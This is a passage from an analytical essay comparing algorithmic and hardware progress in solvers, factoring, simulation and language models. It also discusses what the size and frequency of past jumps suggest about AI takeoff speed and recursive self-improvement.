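| MIP, 2001–2020 | 20-fold | 50-fold | 131% |
| Sparse linear systems, 25 years | 10,000-fold | 1-million-fold | 150% |
| N-body problem, 30 years | 10-million-fold | 10-billion-fold | 143% |
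| Stockfish at chess, 2013–2021 | 8-fold | 32-fold | 167% |

Six of the seven cases are above Grace's range, but this is not good evidence that her estimate is too low, because the cases are not a random sample.

### A broader sample

Sherry and Thompson objected that the advisers had generalised from linear solvers, and collected a broader sample. They chose 11 areas that leading computer science courses have in common, such as cryptography, databases and robotics. For each area they took one textbook per decade since the 1960s, where one existed, for a total of 57.

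They then grouped the algorithms into *families* that solve the same problem, following the textbooks' chapters and indexes. Merge sort and bubble sort, for example, belong to a family of 18 methods that sort a list by comparing its items. To exclude teaching exercises, they required at least one research paper on each problem. This left 113 families, whose history they traced through more than 1,137 papers.

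Sherry and Thompson did not run any programs. They compared formulas for the number of steps an algorithm needs in the worst case, given an input of size n. They dropped constant factors and smaller terms, so 0.5(n² + n) became n², and they counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the remaining formula. The average yearly improvement over t years is

(old steps / new steps)^(1/t) − 1.

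One family of algorithms finds the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list with the largest sum. The original method, from 1977, tries every start and every end and adds up the numbers in between, which takes about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Keeping a running total reduces this to about n². In 1982 Kadane found a method that goes through the list only once, in about n steps. For a list of a million numbers, the work falls from about 10^18 steps to 10^6, an average improvement of 93 percent a year over the 42 years from 1977 to 2019. For a list of a thousand numbers, the same discoveries give an average improvement of only 39 percent a year.

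Sherry and Thompson measured hardware progress with SPECInt, a standard test of processor speed. Their draft gives a 50,000-fold improvement from 1978 to 2017, or about 32 percent a year. The last column of the table gives the median family's progress as a share of hardware progress at that rate.

| Input size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year | Median as a share of hardware, in logarithms |
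|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% | 21% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% | 50% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% | 89% |

On this evidence, Grace's range is about right for the median family when inputs have between a million and a billion items. The advisers' claim also holds if "many areas" means a large minority. It would hold for most areas only if inputs had about a trillion items or more, the size at which the median family has improved more than hardware.

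But the median is a poor guide to any particular problem. Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even for large inputs. Some had already reached the best possible formula, and others may have received little attention. Another 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year. In these families the work originally grew exponentially with the size of the input, and later algorithms made it grow only as a fixed power of that size. One of them, which arranges a search tree so that lookups are as fast as possible on average, went from exponential time to about n log n steps in 1971 alone.

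Dropping constant factors could have distorted these results, because an algorithm with a better formula may do much more work per step. Sherry and Thompson could check this for 65 percent of the families, and including the constants made almost no difference to the size of the improvements. The best-known exception is fast matrix multiplication, where the methods with the best formulas have such large constants that nobody uses them. The starting points may be a bigger problem, because the first algorithm in a family is often brute force, which inflates the later gain. Starting from elimination inflates the gain on the Poisson equation in the same way.

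### What worst-case formulas leave out

This way of measuring would show no progress in SAT solving since the backtracking solvers. Clause learning made some formulas thousands of times faster to solve, but every known solver can still need exponential time on the worst ones. Sherry and Thompson treat a change from one exponential running time to another as no effective improvement, because large inputs remain out of reach. For the same reason, their method would show no progress from cutting planes and presolve in MIP. This makes sense for the worst case, but the formulas that engineers need to solve are usually far from it.

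The two kinds of measurement can give very different results for linear programming. Every version of CPLEX in the planning-problem test used the primal simplex method, whose worst case is exponential, so the advisers' main example shows no progress by worst-case formulas. In 1979, Leonid Khachiyan proved that a different method solves any linear program in polynomial time. That was a major improvement by the formulas, but Bixby writes that people quickly gave up using the method for practical computation.

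Sherry and Thompson also considered only algorithms that give exact answers, which excludes most physics simulation as well as chess and much of machine learning. They did not count savings in memory or better use of parallel processors. Their sample is much broader than Grace's, but they measured theoretical progress. The share of problems on which users saw little improvement is probably smaller than the share of families whose formula did not change.

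### How selection inflates the record

Sherry and Thompson's figures allow an estimate of the effect of looking only at success stories. With inputs of a million items, 30 percent of all algorithm families improved faster than hardware. A little over half of all families improved noticeably, and among those the share was nearly 60 percent. Someone who read only about the families that improved noticeably would therefore conclude that algorithms usually improve faster than hardware.

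Grace warns about this kind of selection, noting that MIP attracted attention after its solvers had become much faster. She found patchier progress on other optimisation problems, such as staff scheduling.

These estimates also come from people who had an interest in showing progress. When PCAST released its report, it said that the United States was spending considerably less on computing research than official figures suggested, and called for more. The planning problem helped make that case. The physics reports behind Grace's simulation estimate were also written to win funding, and Bixby worked for a company that sold solvers. None of this makes the timings wrong, but people in these positions have little reason to look for a problem on which nothing improved.

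Benchmarks introduce a subtler bias, because researchers work on what they can measure. Grace gives the example of speech recognition, where accuracy in one setting is much easier to measure than the range of settings in which a program works well. If developers concentrate on accuracy in one setting, benchmarks will overstate the progress that users care about.

Competitions avoid some of these problems because the organisers choose the formulas, machines and time limit before they know how the solvers will do, and they publish the results even if solvers have barely improved. Someone who compiles a history afterwards can choose the formulas that show the largest gains. Grace found much faster progress in retrospective SAT records than in the competitions.

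Part of that difference is due to the years covered, though. The retrospective tables include the arrival of clause learning in the 1990s, while her competition data begin in 2007. On the harder formulas in the later table, PicoSAT's lead over MiniSat is a speed gain of only 7 to 20 percent per year, compared with about 23 percent in the competitions. Selection may therefore explain less of the gap than it seems to, although three formulas are too few to settle it.

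Developers can also tune a solver to formulas reused from an earlier competition. Grace doubts that this matters much because solvers improved more on random formulas, which are new each time. In her tables, however, solvers improved more only on the harder random formulas.

The result of even a careful rerun depends on the choice of formulas and solvers. Fichte and colleagues rejected one early set of formulas because a modern solver finished almost all of them within a second, and passed over more recent sets partly because some formulas were too big for the 1999 computer. They also left out several solvers without clause learning, the best of which solved fewer than 20 of the 200 formulas even on the 2019 computer. If those had been the old solvers in the comparison, software would have won easily. The near-tie between algorithms and hardware therefore applies to progress after clause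 learning. It also depends on how solved formulas are counted. On average, the new solvers on the old computer solved slightly more formulas than the old solvers on the new computer, but if a formula counts as solved when any solver in a group solved it, both groups solved 124.

### Why the rates might be similar

Hanson thought the similar rates needed explaining, because hardware and algorithms are developed so differently. Huge companies develop hardware in large, coordinated projects, while many small groups develop algorithms and copy one another's ideas. He considered whether both improve quickly because they are digital, but many other digital technologies improve more slowly. He also doubted that better software tools explain the gains in both, or that better algorithms drive the gains in hardware.

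He preferred the explanation that faster computers let people test more algorithms. In a later note he added that people may already know better methods that only become useful on bigger machines. The two explanations lead to different predictions. The match could also come from chance, selection or growing research effort.

| Explanation | Prediction | Useful data |
|---|---|---|
| Coincidence | rates vary widely between fields and don't change when hardware slows | many fields picked at random |
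| Selection | similar rates in famous fields, slower progress elsewhere | problems chosen before anyone knew how they would progress |
| Faster machines make ideas testable | algorithmic progress slows some time after hardware does, but new methods also work well on old machines | new programs run on old machines |
| Faster machines make methods worthwhile | new methods gain little on old machines or small problems | old and new methods timed at several problem sizes |
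| Research on both grew together | progress follows the number of researchers, field by field | records of staff, hours and funding |

Selection and coincidence probably explain much of the match between algorithmic and hardware gains. Many of Sherry and Thompson's algorithm families improved at rates near zero and some improved far faster than hardware, with no cluster around the hardware rate. A survey of a few well-known fields could therefore easily find several that come close to hardware.

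There is also good evidence that faster machines made some methods worthwhile. The number field sieve beats the quadratic sieve only on numbers that were too large for earlier computers to factor. Bixby gives the example of a 1960s branch-and-bound program that ran on a computer that stored its data on tape. Jumping between branches was impractical, so the program had to follow each branch to the bottom before trying another. On 1970s computers, a solver could move to whichever branch looked most promising.

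SAT solving fits the testing explanation better. The new solvers beat the old ones even on the 1999 computer, so they would have been useful in 1999. Developing them may still have required faster machines, since Fichte and colleagues note that comparing more than ten solvers on a few hundred formulas can take months of running time. The results don't show how many of the ideas came from such experiments.

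Hanson also used his theory to forecast that progress would slow for algorithms that work one step at a time and continue for parallel ones, because individual processors had almost stopped getting faster while parallel hardware was still improving. Linear programming fits this fairly well. Its algorithms improved little after 2004, and Bixby reports that barrier methods, which can use many cores, increasingly beat simplex methods, which cannot. But that slowdown was already visible when Hanson wrote. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) cites the MIP record as evidence against the theory, since solvers kept advancing after hardware gains had stalled. The theory could still hold if algorithmic gains lag hardware gains by long enough, which makes it hard to test without several more decades of data.

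Research effort is the explanation with the least data. Factoring records give it some support, since they grew slowly in the decade after the prizes ended even though computers kept improving. But researchers improved 34 percent of the known families in the 1970s and a smaller share in later decades, when computer science was a much larger field. Diminishing returns could explain that, but to measure them we would need to know how much work went into each improvement. Grace points out that it is hard to know even how many hours one person spent on a chess program, or how many of its ideas came from other people.

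Funding decisions depend on which explanation is right. Hanson argues that if hardware drives algorithmic progress, governments should subsidise hardware research first, because the algorithms will follow with only a short delay. If research effort drives it, cutting support for algorithms would do much more harm.

### When a method pays off only on large problems

Statements such as "half of the progress came from algorithms" assume that the contributions of algorithms and hardware can be separated. Suppose an old method takes n² steps and a new one takes 1,000n. In the time available, an old computer can do a million steps and a new one can do a trillion.

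| Largest problem solved | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 1,000 items | 1 million items |
| New method | 1,000 items | 1 billion items |

Together, the new method and the new computer make it possible to solve problems a million times larger. If the computer comes first, it accounts for a thousandfold gain and the method for another thousandfold, an even split on a logarithmic scale. If the method comes first, it brings no gain, and the computer accounts for the whole millionfold increase. Both accounts are correct, so no single percentage describes the method's contribution.

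The gains from better algorithms can grow with the scale of the computation. One family of algorithms that Sherry and Thompson studied finds the stored item most similar to a given one. By their formulas, better algorithms made this about 15 times faster for a hundred items and about 4 million times faster for a hundred million. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports the same pattern in language models. Efficiency improved by tens of thousands of times for developers using the most computation, but gains were much closer to those from hardware for developers using less.

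*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the problem into equations. Analysts usually assume that C = A × T, where C is an AI system's capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation used in training. They then attribute to A any growth in C that T does not explain. An extreme alternative is

C = T × min(A, T),

in which better algorithms help only until A reaches T. While T is larger than A, the two equations give identical results, so past data from that period could not tell them apart. If T stopped growing, however, the first equation would allow algorithms to raise C indefinitely, while the second would cap it at T².

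Cause and effect may also run the other way. The same paper suggests that researchers may have developed methods that help most on large problems because they expected to have more computing power. If hardware had improved more slowly, they might have put more work into methods that help on small problems.

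## How often jumps occur

To be counted consistently, a jump must have the same definition in every series: a reduction in computing time by a factor of ten or more from one method or version to the next, for the same task and size on the same hardware. Each series starts with the best method that was practical when the record begins. A gain that spans several versions doesn't count, however large, because it may be the product of many small ones.

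| Series | Years | Tenfold steps | Largest step | Share of logarithmic gain | Years of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, one formula (ssa2670-136) | 1994–2008 | 2 | 62-fold | 57% | |
| SAT, competition winners | 2002–2022 | | | | |
| MIP, CPLEX | 1991–2007 | 1 | 10-fold | 22% | at most 6 |
| MIP, Gurobi | 2009–2015 | 0 | under 3-fold | under 30% | under 2 |
| Linear programming, CPLEX | 1988–2004 | | | | |
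| Factoring methods, 250 digits | 1970–1990 | 2 | 76 billion-fold, by formula | | |
| Factoring, NFS programs | 1996–2026 | none clear | 3- to 9-fold | 18–38% | 5–15 |
| Poisson equation, 64 points a side | 1950–1984 | 2 | 64-fold | 41% | |
| Magnet sampling, 64 spins a side, 3D | 1987 | 1 | 200-fold | | |
| Fusion program AORSA | by 2004 | 1 | 27-fold | | |
| Lattice QCD | 2001–2006 | | | | |
| Chess, Swedish list | 1984–2018 | | | | about 5 |
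| Go, Ing challenge | until 2000 | | | | about 4 |

That makes nine tenfold steps, if both versions of AORSA ran on the same machine.

Many cells are empty because the records lack the necessary detail. SAT competitions report the number of formulas solved, which doesn't convert into a speedup. For linear programming, the best-documented problem became 477 times faster between 1988 and 1997 and another 91 times faster by 2003, but several CPLEX releases came out between those timings. The lattice QCD formulas cover 2001 and 2006 but no year between. For the factoring methods, the magnet and AORSA, nobody recorded the total gain on the same task, so the largest step's share is unknown. Chess ratings and Go handicaps convert too roughly into computation, and their figures for years of trend include gains from better machines. The NFS row uses the fall in cost in September 2026, which also came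 partly from hardware.

Another reason the last column is mostly empty is that in several series the largest step is also the first, so there is no earlier rate to compare it with. This is probably because people tend to begin the history of a modern method when it beat the old one. A series that starts just before a jump is certain to contain one, which raises the count.

Small changes to the task also change the number of jumps. For a 100-digit number, factoring has one jump instead of two, because NFS doesn't beat the quadratic sieve at that length. Multigrid's 48-fold gain on the Poisson equation equals 39 years of progress at the trend rate if the trend starts in 1950, but only seven if it starts with elimination in 1947. In the SAT timings that Grace reproduces, Chaff cut the time on ssa2670-136 from 0.22 to 0.02 seconds. That is an 11-fold gain, but the times are rounded, so the true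 gain could be anywhere from 9-fold to 15-fold. On another formula, design_1, Chaff was 99 times faster than GRASP, so it was a jump on at least some formulas.

Whether a newer SAT solver outperforms an older one can even depend on the computer. Fichte and colleagues ran GRASP (1996) and siege (2003) on computers from 1999 and 2019. On the 1999 computer, GRASP solved 73 formulas and siege solved 37. On the 2019 computer, GRASP solved 76 and siege solved 93.

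### What a handful of jumps can establish

Factoring has the longest record, with two clear jumps since the 1970s. On a generous count, the move to GPUs in 2026 is a third. Three jumps in about 50 years might suggest one about every 17 years.

Three events cannot support a figure that precise. Suppose that jumps arrive independently and at a constant rate, and that m of them are expected in 50 years. The probability of seeing exactly k is then

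e^(−m) m^k / k!.

If m were 0.62, three or more jumps would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. If m were 8.77, three or fewer would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. The 95 percent range is therefore about 0.6 to 8.8 expected jumps, or one every 6 to 81 years. The same calculation for other counts gives:

| Jumps seen in 50 years | Expected number, 95% range | Average wait for a jump |
|---|---|---|
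| 0 | up to 3.7 | 14 years or more |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 9 to 2,000 years |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 6 to 81 years |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 3 to 10 years |

Narrowing the range until its ends are within a factor of two would take about 30 jumps, or 500 years of records at three jumps every 50 years. Short series without a jump constrain the rate even less. Gurobi's six years without one are compatible with a true rate of one jump every two years.

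Both assumptions are also sometimes false. Jumps are not independent when one idea prompts several others. Wolff's cluster method for magnets followed Swendsen and Wang's by two years and built directly on it. NFS builds on the quadratic sieve, so the two big steps in factoring are also related. If all three factoring jumps came from a single idea, there was only one independent event, and the range widens to between 9 and 2,000 years.

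The rate of jumps also changes over time. Multigrid is already close to the theoretical limit for the Poisson equation, so no more large jumps are possible on that task. Research effort changes too. The prizes for factoring ended in 2007, and in 2026 AI agents took over much of the programming that had delayed new records.

Pooling all the series would give more jumps and a narrower range for the jump rate. But people remember most of these series because progress in them was fast, so the pooled estimate would probably be too high.

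### When algorithm families improved

Sherry and Thompson's textbook sample is less exposed to that problem, and it includes dates. Its 113 families contain 276 algorithms that were either the first in their family or an improvement on the worst-case formula. Excluding the first algorithm in each family leaves 163 improvements, or 1.44 per family.

Many of these would count as jumps on a large enough input. For a problem with a million items, going from n² steps to n log n reduces the number of steps by a factor of about 50,000. Some improvements would be too small to count, such as going from n^2.9 to n^2.8, which reduces the steps by only a factor of four at that size.

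In the 1970s, 34 percent of the known algorithm families improved. At that rate, a family would wait about 24 years on average for an improvement. Later decades were slower, so the typical wait has been longer since. Particular kinds of improvement are rarer. From 1940 to 2019, a family whose best algorithm took n³ steps had a 1.55 percent chance per year of moving to n², which gives a chance of about 54 percent over 50 years. A family at n² had a 0.5 percent chance per year of moving to n, or about 22 percent over 50 years.

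The exact figures depend on how the algorithms are grouped into families. In an earlier draft, Sherry and Thompson had 128 families, and 30 percent of those known in the 1970s improved during that decade. The share declines afterwards in both versions, so the decline doesn't seem to be an artifact of the grouping. Besides diminishing returns, they suggest another possible cause, that researchers moved on to approximate algorithms.

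Improvements can also cluster within a family. The problem of finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum dates from 1977, and all three of its improvements came by 1982. Nothing has improved the formula since, because any method has to read the whole list. If three improvements fell at random between 1977 and 2019, the chance of all three landing in the first five years would be about 1 in 600. The 1971 gain on optimal search trees also came in two steps, one by Knuth and one by Hu and Tucker. Both examples are hand-picked, but they fit a pattern in which a burst of work follows a new problem and ends when somebody finds the best possible answer.

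Algorithm families also differ widely in how often they improve. Just under half of the 113 families show little or no improvement. If the 163 improvements had been distributed randomly among the families, about 24 percent would have had none. This comparison is rough, because the "little or no improvement" group includes families with small gains, and some families are much younger than others. Still, it suggests that improvements are concentrated in certain families, so a single rate would describe few of them well.

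### Why averages hide jumps

Sherry and Thompson describe algorithmic improvements as "large, but infrequent", whereas Grace describes a relatively smooth curve. The descriptions differ partly because Grace's series mostly average over many problems.

Suppose a solver takes 1,000 seconds on each of ten formulas. Each year, a new method cuts the time for a different formula to one second and leaves the other nine unchanged. After ten years, every formula has had one thousandfold jump, but whether the solver as a whole has had a jump depends on how the ten times are averaged.

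| Average | Gain from the first method | Gain from the tenth method | Jumps in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total running time | 1.1-fold | 101-fold | 1 |
| Geometric mean of speedups | 2-fold | 2-fold | 0 |
| Ordinary mean of speedups | 101-fold | 101-fold | 10 |

The same progress looks perfectly steady when measured by the geometric mean of running times but sudden when measured by total running time, which barely changes for years until the solver speeds up on the last slow formula. The geometric mean suits a logarithmic scale and is the usual choice for solvers, but it makes jumps in a broad benchmark very hard to find. Gurobi can therefore have a zero in the first table even though one of its changes brought a millionfold gain on a single model.

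Real data are similarly uneven. Grace's two-year comparisons of random SAT formulas, at the 25th percentile of difficulty, include seven where the formulas had taken more than 100 seconds. In those, the later time averaged 12 percent of the earlier one, roughly an eightfold gain. In the ten where the formulas had taken less than a second, the later time was 57 percent longer on average. The mean over all the comparisons is a 22 percent reduction, far from the average for either group.

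Old methods can even keep an advantage on a few problems. In a talk on the SAT Museum, Biere and colleagues gave full results for 32 solvers. Boehm1, a backtracking solver from 1992, solved only 57 of the 400 formulas from the 2021 competition, but none of the other 31 solvers managed three of those. (Nobody can check an answer against other solvers when only one of them finds it, so a bug is possible.)

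Delays in putting ideas into use make recorded progress look even smoother. The dual simplex method took forty years to mature in software, and multigrid took about thirty to reach lattice QCD. If a hundredfold improvement reaches users through four releases, each a little over three times better than the last, no release counts as a jump.

Bundling can have the opposite effect, as when CPLEX 6.5 combined many modest ideas in one large step. It also makes it hard to know which idea caused the improvement. Biere and colleagues' results suggest that most of the clearest jump in the SAT Museum came from changes other than preprocessing, although they associate the jump with the arrival of preprocessing around 2005. The table gives the number of formulas solved by the best solver from before 2005, by MiniSat's 2005 version alone, and by the winning combination of MiniSat with the SatELite preprocessor.

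| Competition set | Best before 2005 | MiniSat 2005 | MiniSat with SatELite | Best by 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 (100 formulas) | 48 | 61 | 64 | 80 |
| 2011 (300) | 125 | 153 | 156 | 249 |
| 2019 (400) | 52 | 133 | 135 | 258 |
| 2020 (400) | 47 | 88 | 83 | 277 |
| 2021 (400) | 69 | 141 | 118 | 290 |
| 2022 (400) | 77 | 135 | 148 | 284 |

MiniSat alone achieved most of the increase on every set, and on two of them it did better without the preprocessor. The comparison is imperfect because the two entries may have used different versions of MiniSat. MiniSat was itself a combination of improvements, with shorter learned clauses, better scoring of variables and faster bookkeeping. The 2005 step was the largest on five of the six sets and tied with 2003 for the largest on the oldest set. It accounts for 16 to 37 percent of the increase in formulas solved from 2001 to 2022. These are shares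 of a count, so they can't fill the empty cells in the first table.

Competitions also distort the record because they take place only every year or two. A line drawn between the results of two competitions makes a sudden improvement look gradual. Sparse data can also create apparent jumps, so the distortion can go either way.

### AI Impacts' search for discontinuities

The broadest count of abrupt progress in technology comes from AI Impacts, which measures a discontinuity by how many years ahead of trend it arrived. It calls a discontinuity "substantial" if it was at least ten years ahead, "large" if it was at least a hundred, and "robust" if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from the earlier trend. Across 38 trends, the project found 63 events that produced 88 substantial discontinuities. Only ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust, and 12 of the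 38 trends contained such a discontinuity.

The project did not study SAT solving, factoring, mathematical programming or physics simulation. Its closest cases were chess programs and image recognition, and neither had a jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate. AlexNet, the neural network with which Hinton's team won the 2012 ImageNet contest, also fell below that threshold, although the researchers had only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

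The project's counts are an uncertain guide to other fields, partly because the researchers went looking for abrupt cases. They also had not finished investigating about fifty of the roughly ninety suggestions of possibly abrupt change they had collected (AI Impacts, 2019).

Defining a jump by years of progress also selects different events from defining it as a tenfold gain. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and counts as roughly 400 years of progress, because ships had been growing slowly. CPLEX 6.5 brought a tenfold gain but at most six years of progress, because the solver was already improving fast. At the 1.8-fold yearly rate of MIP solvers, a release would have to be more than 10^25 times faster than its predecessor to count as a century of progress. The number of years also depends on the shape assumed for the trend. If ship sizes were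 accelerating towards a limit in the 1860s, as the Royal Navy's seemed to be, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

Some of the ten events came from gradual progress that crossed a threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919, which was about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly about 1,600 miles. Similarly, a SAT solver's gradual speedup on a formula doesn't affect the record until its solving time drops below the time limit.

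By AI Impacts' measure, most of the jumps in the first table are either too small to count or have no earlier trend to compare with. CPLEX 6.5 is too small. The 2026 factoring step equals 5 to 15 years of progress at the earlier rate, but it came six and a half years after the previous record, so it was at most about eight years ahead of trend. Multigrid is the best candidate. Measured from 1950, it equals 39 years of progress at the earlier rate but came after only 13, so it was about 26 years ahead of trend, which is a substantial discontinuity but not a large one.

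## What these series say about the pace of AI progress

Grace's survey grew out of a dispute over how quickly machine intelligence could improve itself. On one side, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that an AI could make very large gains by working on its own design. One of his main examples was human evolution. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but people can do vastly more. If AI behaves similarly, a few insights might put one project far ahead of all the others.

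Hanson had argued against this in a 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky. He thought most innovation consists of many small gains that competitors copy from one another, and he expected the same of AI. Christiano reached a related conclusion in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He expected that before anyone built an AI powerful enough to transform the economy, someone would have built a slightly worse one that was already very valuable. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

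### A few large insights or many small ones

These views suggest what a SAT solver's record should look like, though they were not forecasts about SAT solvers. If a few insights matter most, the largest steps should account for most of the logarithmic gain. If Hanson is right, jumps should be rare and the largest steps not much bigger than the rest. Christiano's view allows for jumps on problems that few people are working on.

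Progress in software that many people were already improving mostly fits Hanson's view. The two largest of CPLEX's eleven steps accounted for 39 percent of its gain, no Gurobi release up to 2015 came near a tenfold speedup, and recent SAT competition winners solved a few more formulas than the runners-up. The arrival of clause learning, cluster sampling and multigrid fits Yudkowsky's view better. Christiano's exception covers some of the jumps, such as multigrid, which had few users for its first decade or so. It doesn't cover CPLEX 6.5, which brought a tenfold gain in a market where companies competed for customers.

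Yudkowsky's scenario also requires a group to keep its lead, and the evidence for that is weaker. Weis broke the factoring record sixteen days after Lu did, and several groups soon matched Lüscher's savings in simulating quarks. Secrecy may not help much either. Anthropic (2026) says in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that one of its unreleased models found the core of a new SAT algorithm on 16 October, and that OpenAI independently reported a similar result at about the same time. A lead of a few weeks could still matter if AI progress became fast enough to bring a large gain in that time.

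### Whether mature fields are a fair guide

The main objection to using these records is that SAT solving and factoring are exactly defined problems whose methods hundreds of specialists have refined for decades. Research on general intelligence is younger, and its largest advances may come from finding a simple new design or a better way to frame the problem. If so, slow progress in the older fields would be a poor guide to the pace of AI progress.

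Grace chose these fields because long, clean records exist almost nowhere else, but having such records doesn't make the fields representative.

A better reply is that the records include the early years of some methods. In the SAT timings, the largest speedups came within about a decade of the first clause-learning solver. For the problem of finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum, all the improvements came in the first five years. If AI is at a similar stage, its progress should be more uneven than that of a modern solver. The objection is therefore a reason to expect larger steps in AI than the solver records show on average, though we can't infer from it how much larger.

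The objection is also weaker for some parts of AI than for others. Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text and measure its average error. Reducing the computation needed to reach a given error is as well defined as factoring a number, and thousands of people now work on it. Making a model better at research or at running a business is much harder to define, and the solver records provide little evidence about progress on it.

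### Progress in AI models themselves

Several groups have measured algorithmic progress in AI directly, so researchers no longer have to rely only on analogies. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* found that the computation needed to match AlexNet's accuracy at recognising images fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Moore's law would have made hardware about 11 times cheaper over the same period. On a logarithmic scale, the algorithmic gain was 158 percent of the hardware gain, which is above Grace's range but similar to several of the solver cases.

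The standard estimate for language models used to come from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024). Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to hundreds of published systems and concluded that training had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They could not run old and new designs side by side, and they assumed that an improvement saves the same proportion of computation at every scale.

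Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models, removed or replaced one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computation each model needed to reach the same error. Most improvements saved less than half of the computation. Together, the tested changes made training 7.9 times more efficient, well below the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Multiplying the gains of successive solver versions can overstate total progress in the same way.

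They then trained two network designs at a range of sizes: the older LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time, and the transformer, introduced in 2017, which compares all the pieces of a passage with one another. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a fairly high error to 29-fold at a lower error, which takes more computation to reach. Extending the curves to the amount of computation typical of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold.

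A second change also helped more at larger scales. Influential guidance from 2020 was to spend most of any additional computation on larger networks. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that network size and the amount of training text should grow together. The table gives the estimated gains at the scale of a leading model in 2023.

| Change | Gain | Share of logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
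| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of network size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The first two changes account for 88 percent of the gain. This is very uneven compared with the solver series, and Gundlach and colleagues describe progress as more punctuated than smooth trends suggest. The total gain is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure. If many small improvements explained all of that difference, the two large changes would still account for 72 percent of the larger total.

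The switch to transformers counts as a jump at the scale of 2017 but not at the smallest scale tested. As with the number field sieve, part of its later gain came from larger computations rather than new ideas. Progress can therefore look steady because developers steadily spend more on computation. The measured rate also depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. A recent type of transformer, which uses only part of its network for each piece of text, gains about 63 percent a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs. Its advantage over ordinary transformers is a constant twofold, so the rate against that baseline is zero.

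The main weakness is the extrapolation. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and the 2023 figures depend on the experiments' trends continuing over several more orders of magnitude of computation. When the researchers varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer slopes by 25 percent either way, the two large changes still accounted for most of the gain. They did not test improvements in training data, but they cite a September 2026 podcast by Patel and Han whose title attributes most recent progress in this kind of training to data.

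The forum post *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* argued that deep learning achieved its 44-fold gain without any breakthrough in how computation grows with problem size. That may be right for image recognition, but the transformer appears to have been such a breakthrough for language models.

Later work partly supports this account. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and colleagues accept that there is evidence for gains that grow with scale. But they say better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019, when it came out, and 2026. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs cannot explain this. If the figure is right, many smaller improvements since then have together mattered a great deal. The figure may be too high, because training time also falls when chips get faster,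 and they don't say how they removed that effect.

Estimates of AI's yearly improvement vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues' work implies a gain of 1.5-fold a year at small scales and 2.5-fold at the largest, while a 2026 estimate for the whole process of building a model is tenfold. Over ten years, the lowest of these rates compounds to a 58-fold gain and the highest to a ten-billion-fold one. The estimates differ partly because they cover different things, but they are too far apart to show whether AI has improved faster than the solvers.

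### How software responds to research effort

A yearly rate of improvement is a poor guide to the future if the number of researchers is also changing. Economists therefore estimate the *return to research*, written r, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is 2, doubling the total effort makes the software four times as efficient.

The value r = 1 is important for an AI that improves itself. Suppose AI does all the research, and software that is twice as efficient does twice as much research per day. The next doubling of efficiency requires the total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), but the work now goes twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

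2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, the doublings come faster and faster, and if r is below 1, they slow down.

The central estimates of r in Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) were roughly 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for SAT solvers. Davidson and Houlden (2025) later estimated r for AI software itself, in work for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They used a middle value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how much a shortage of computation for experiments would slow the research.

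Cunningham and colleagues estimate that r is about 1 for AI, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. On a common index of AI capability, each additional point requires algorithms that are about 15 percent more efficient. They calculate that if r is 1, progress can accelerate without growth in staff or computation only if each additional point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. The last column of the table repeats their calculation for the other values of r.

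| Basis for r | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.8 | 19% longer | 19% |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 6% shorter | 14% |
| SAT solving | 3.5 | 39% shorter | 4% |
| AI, Cunningham and colleagues | 1.0 | the same | 15% |
| AI, Forethought's low value | 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | 38% |
| AI, Forethought's middle value | 1.2 | 11% shorter | 13% |
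| AI, Forethought's high value | 3.6 | 39% shorter | 4% |

Cunningham and colleagues used reports of how much AI helps engineers to estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents launched. That is too little for self-sustaining acceleration if AI research resembles chess or linear programming, but more than enough if it resembles SAT solving. They add that the gain has been rising.

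The SAT estimate deserves the least weight because SAT progress is hard to express as a single speedup. Research effort is hard to measure in all of these fields. The estimate for AI is no more certain. If algorithmic efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold, r would be 0.83, and if it grew tenfold, r would be 2.1.

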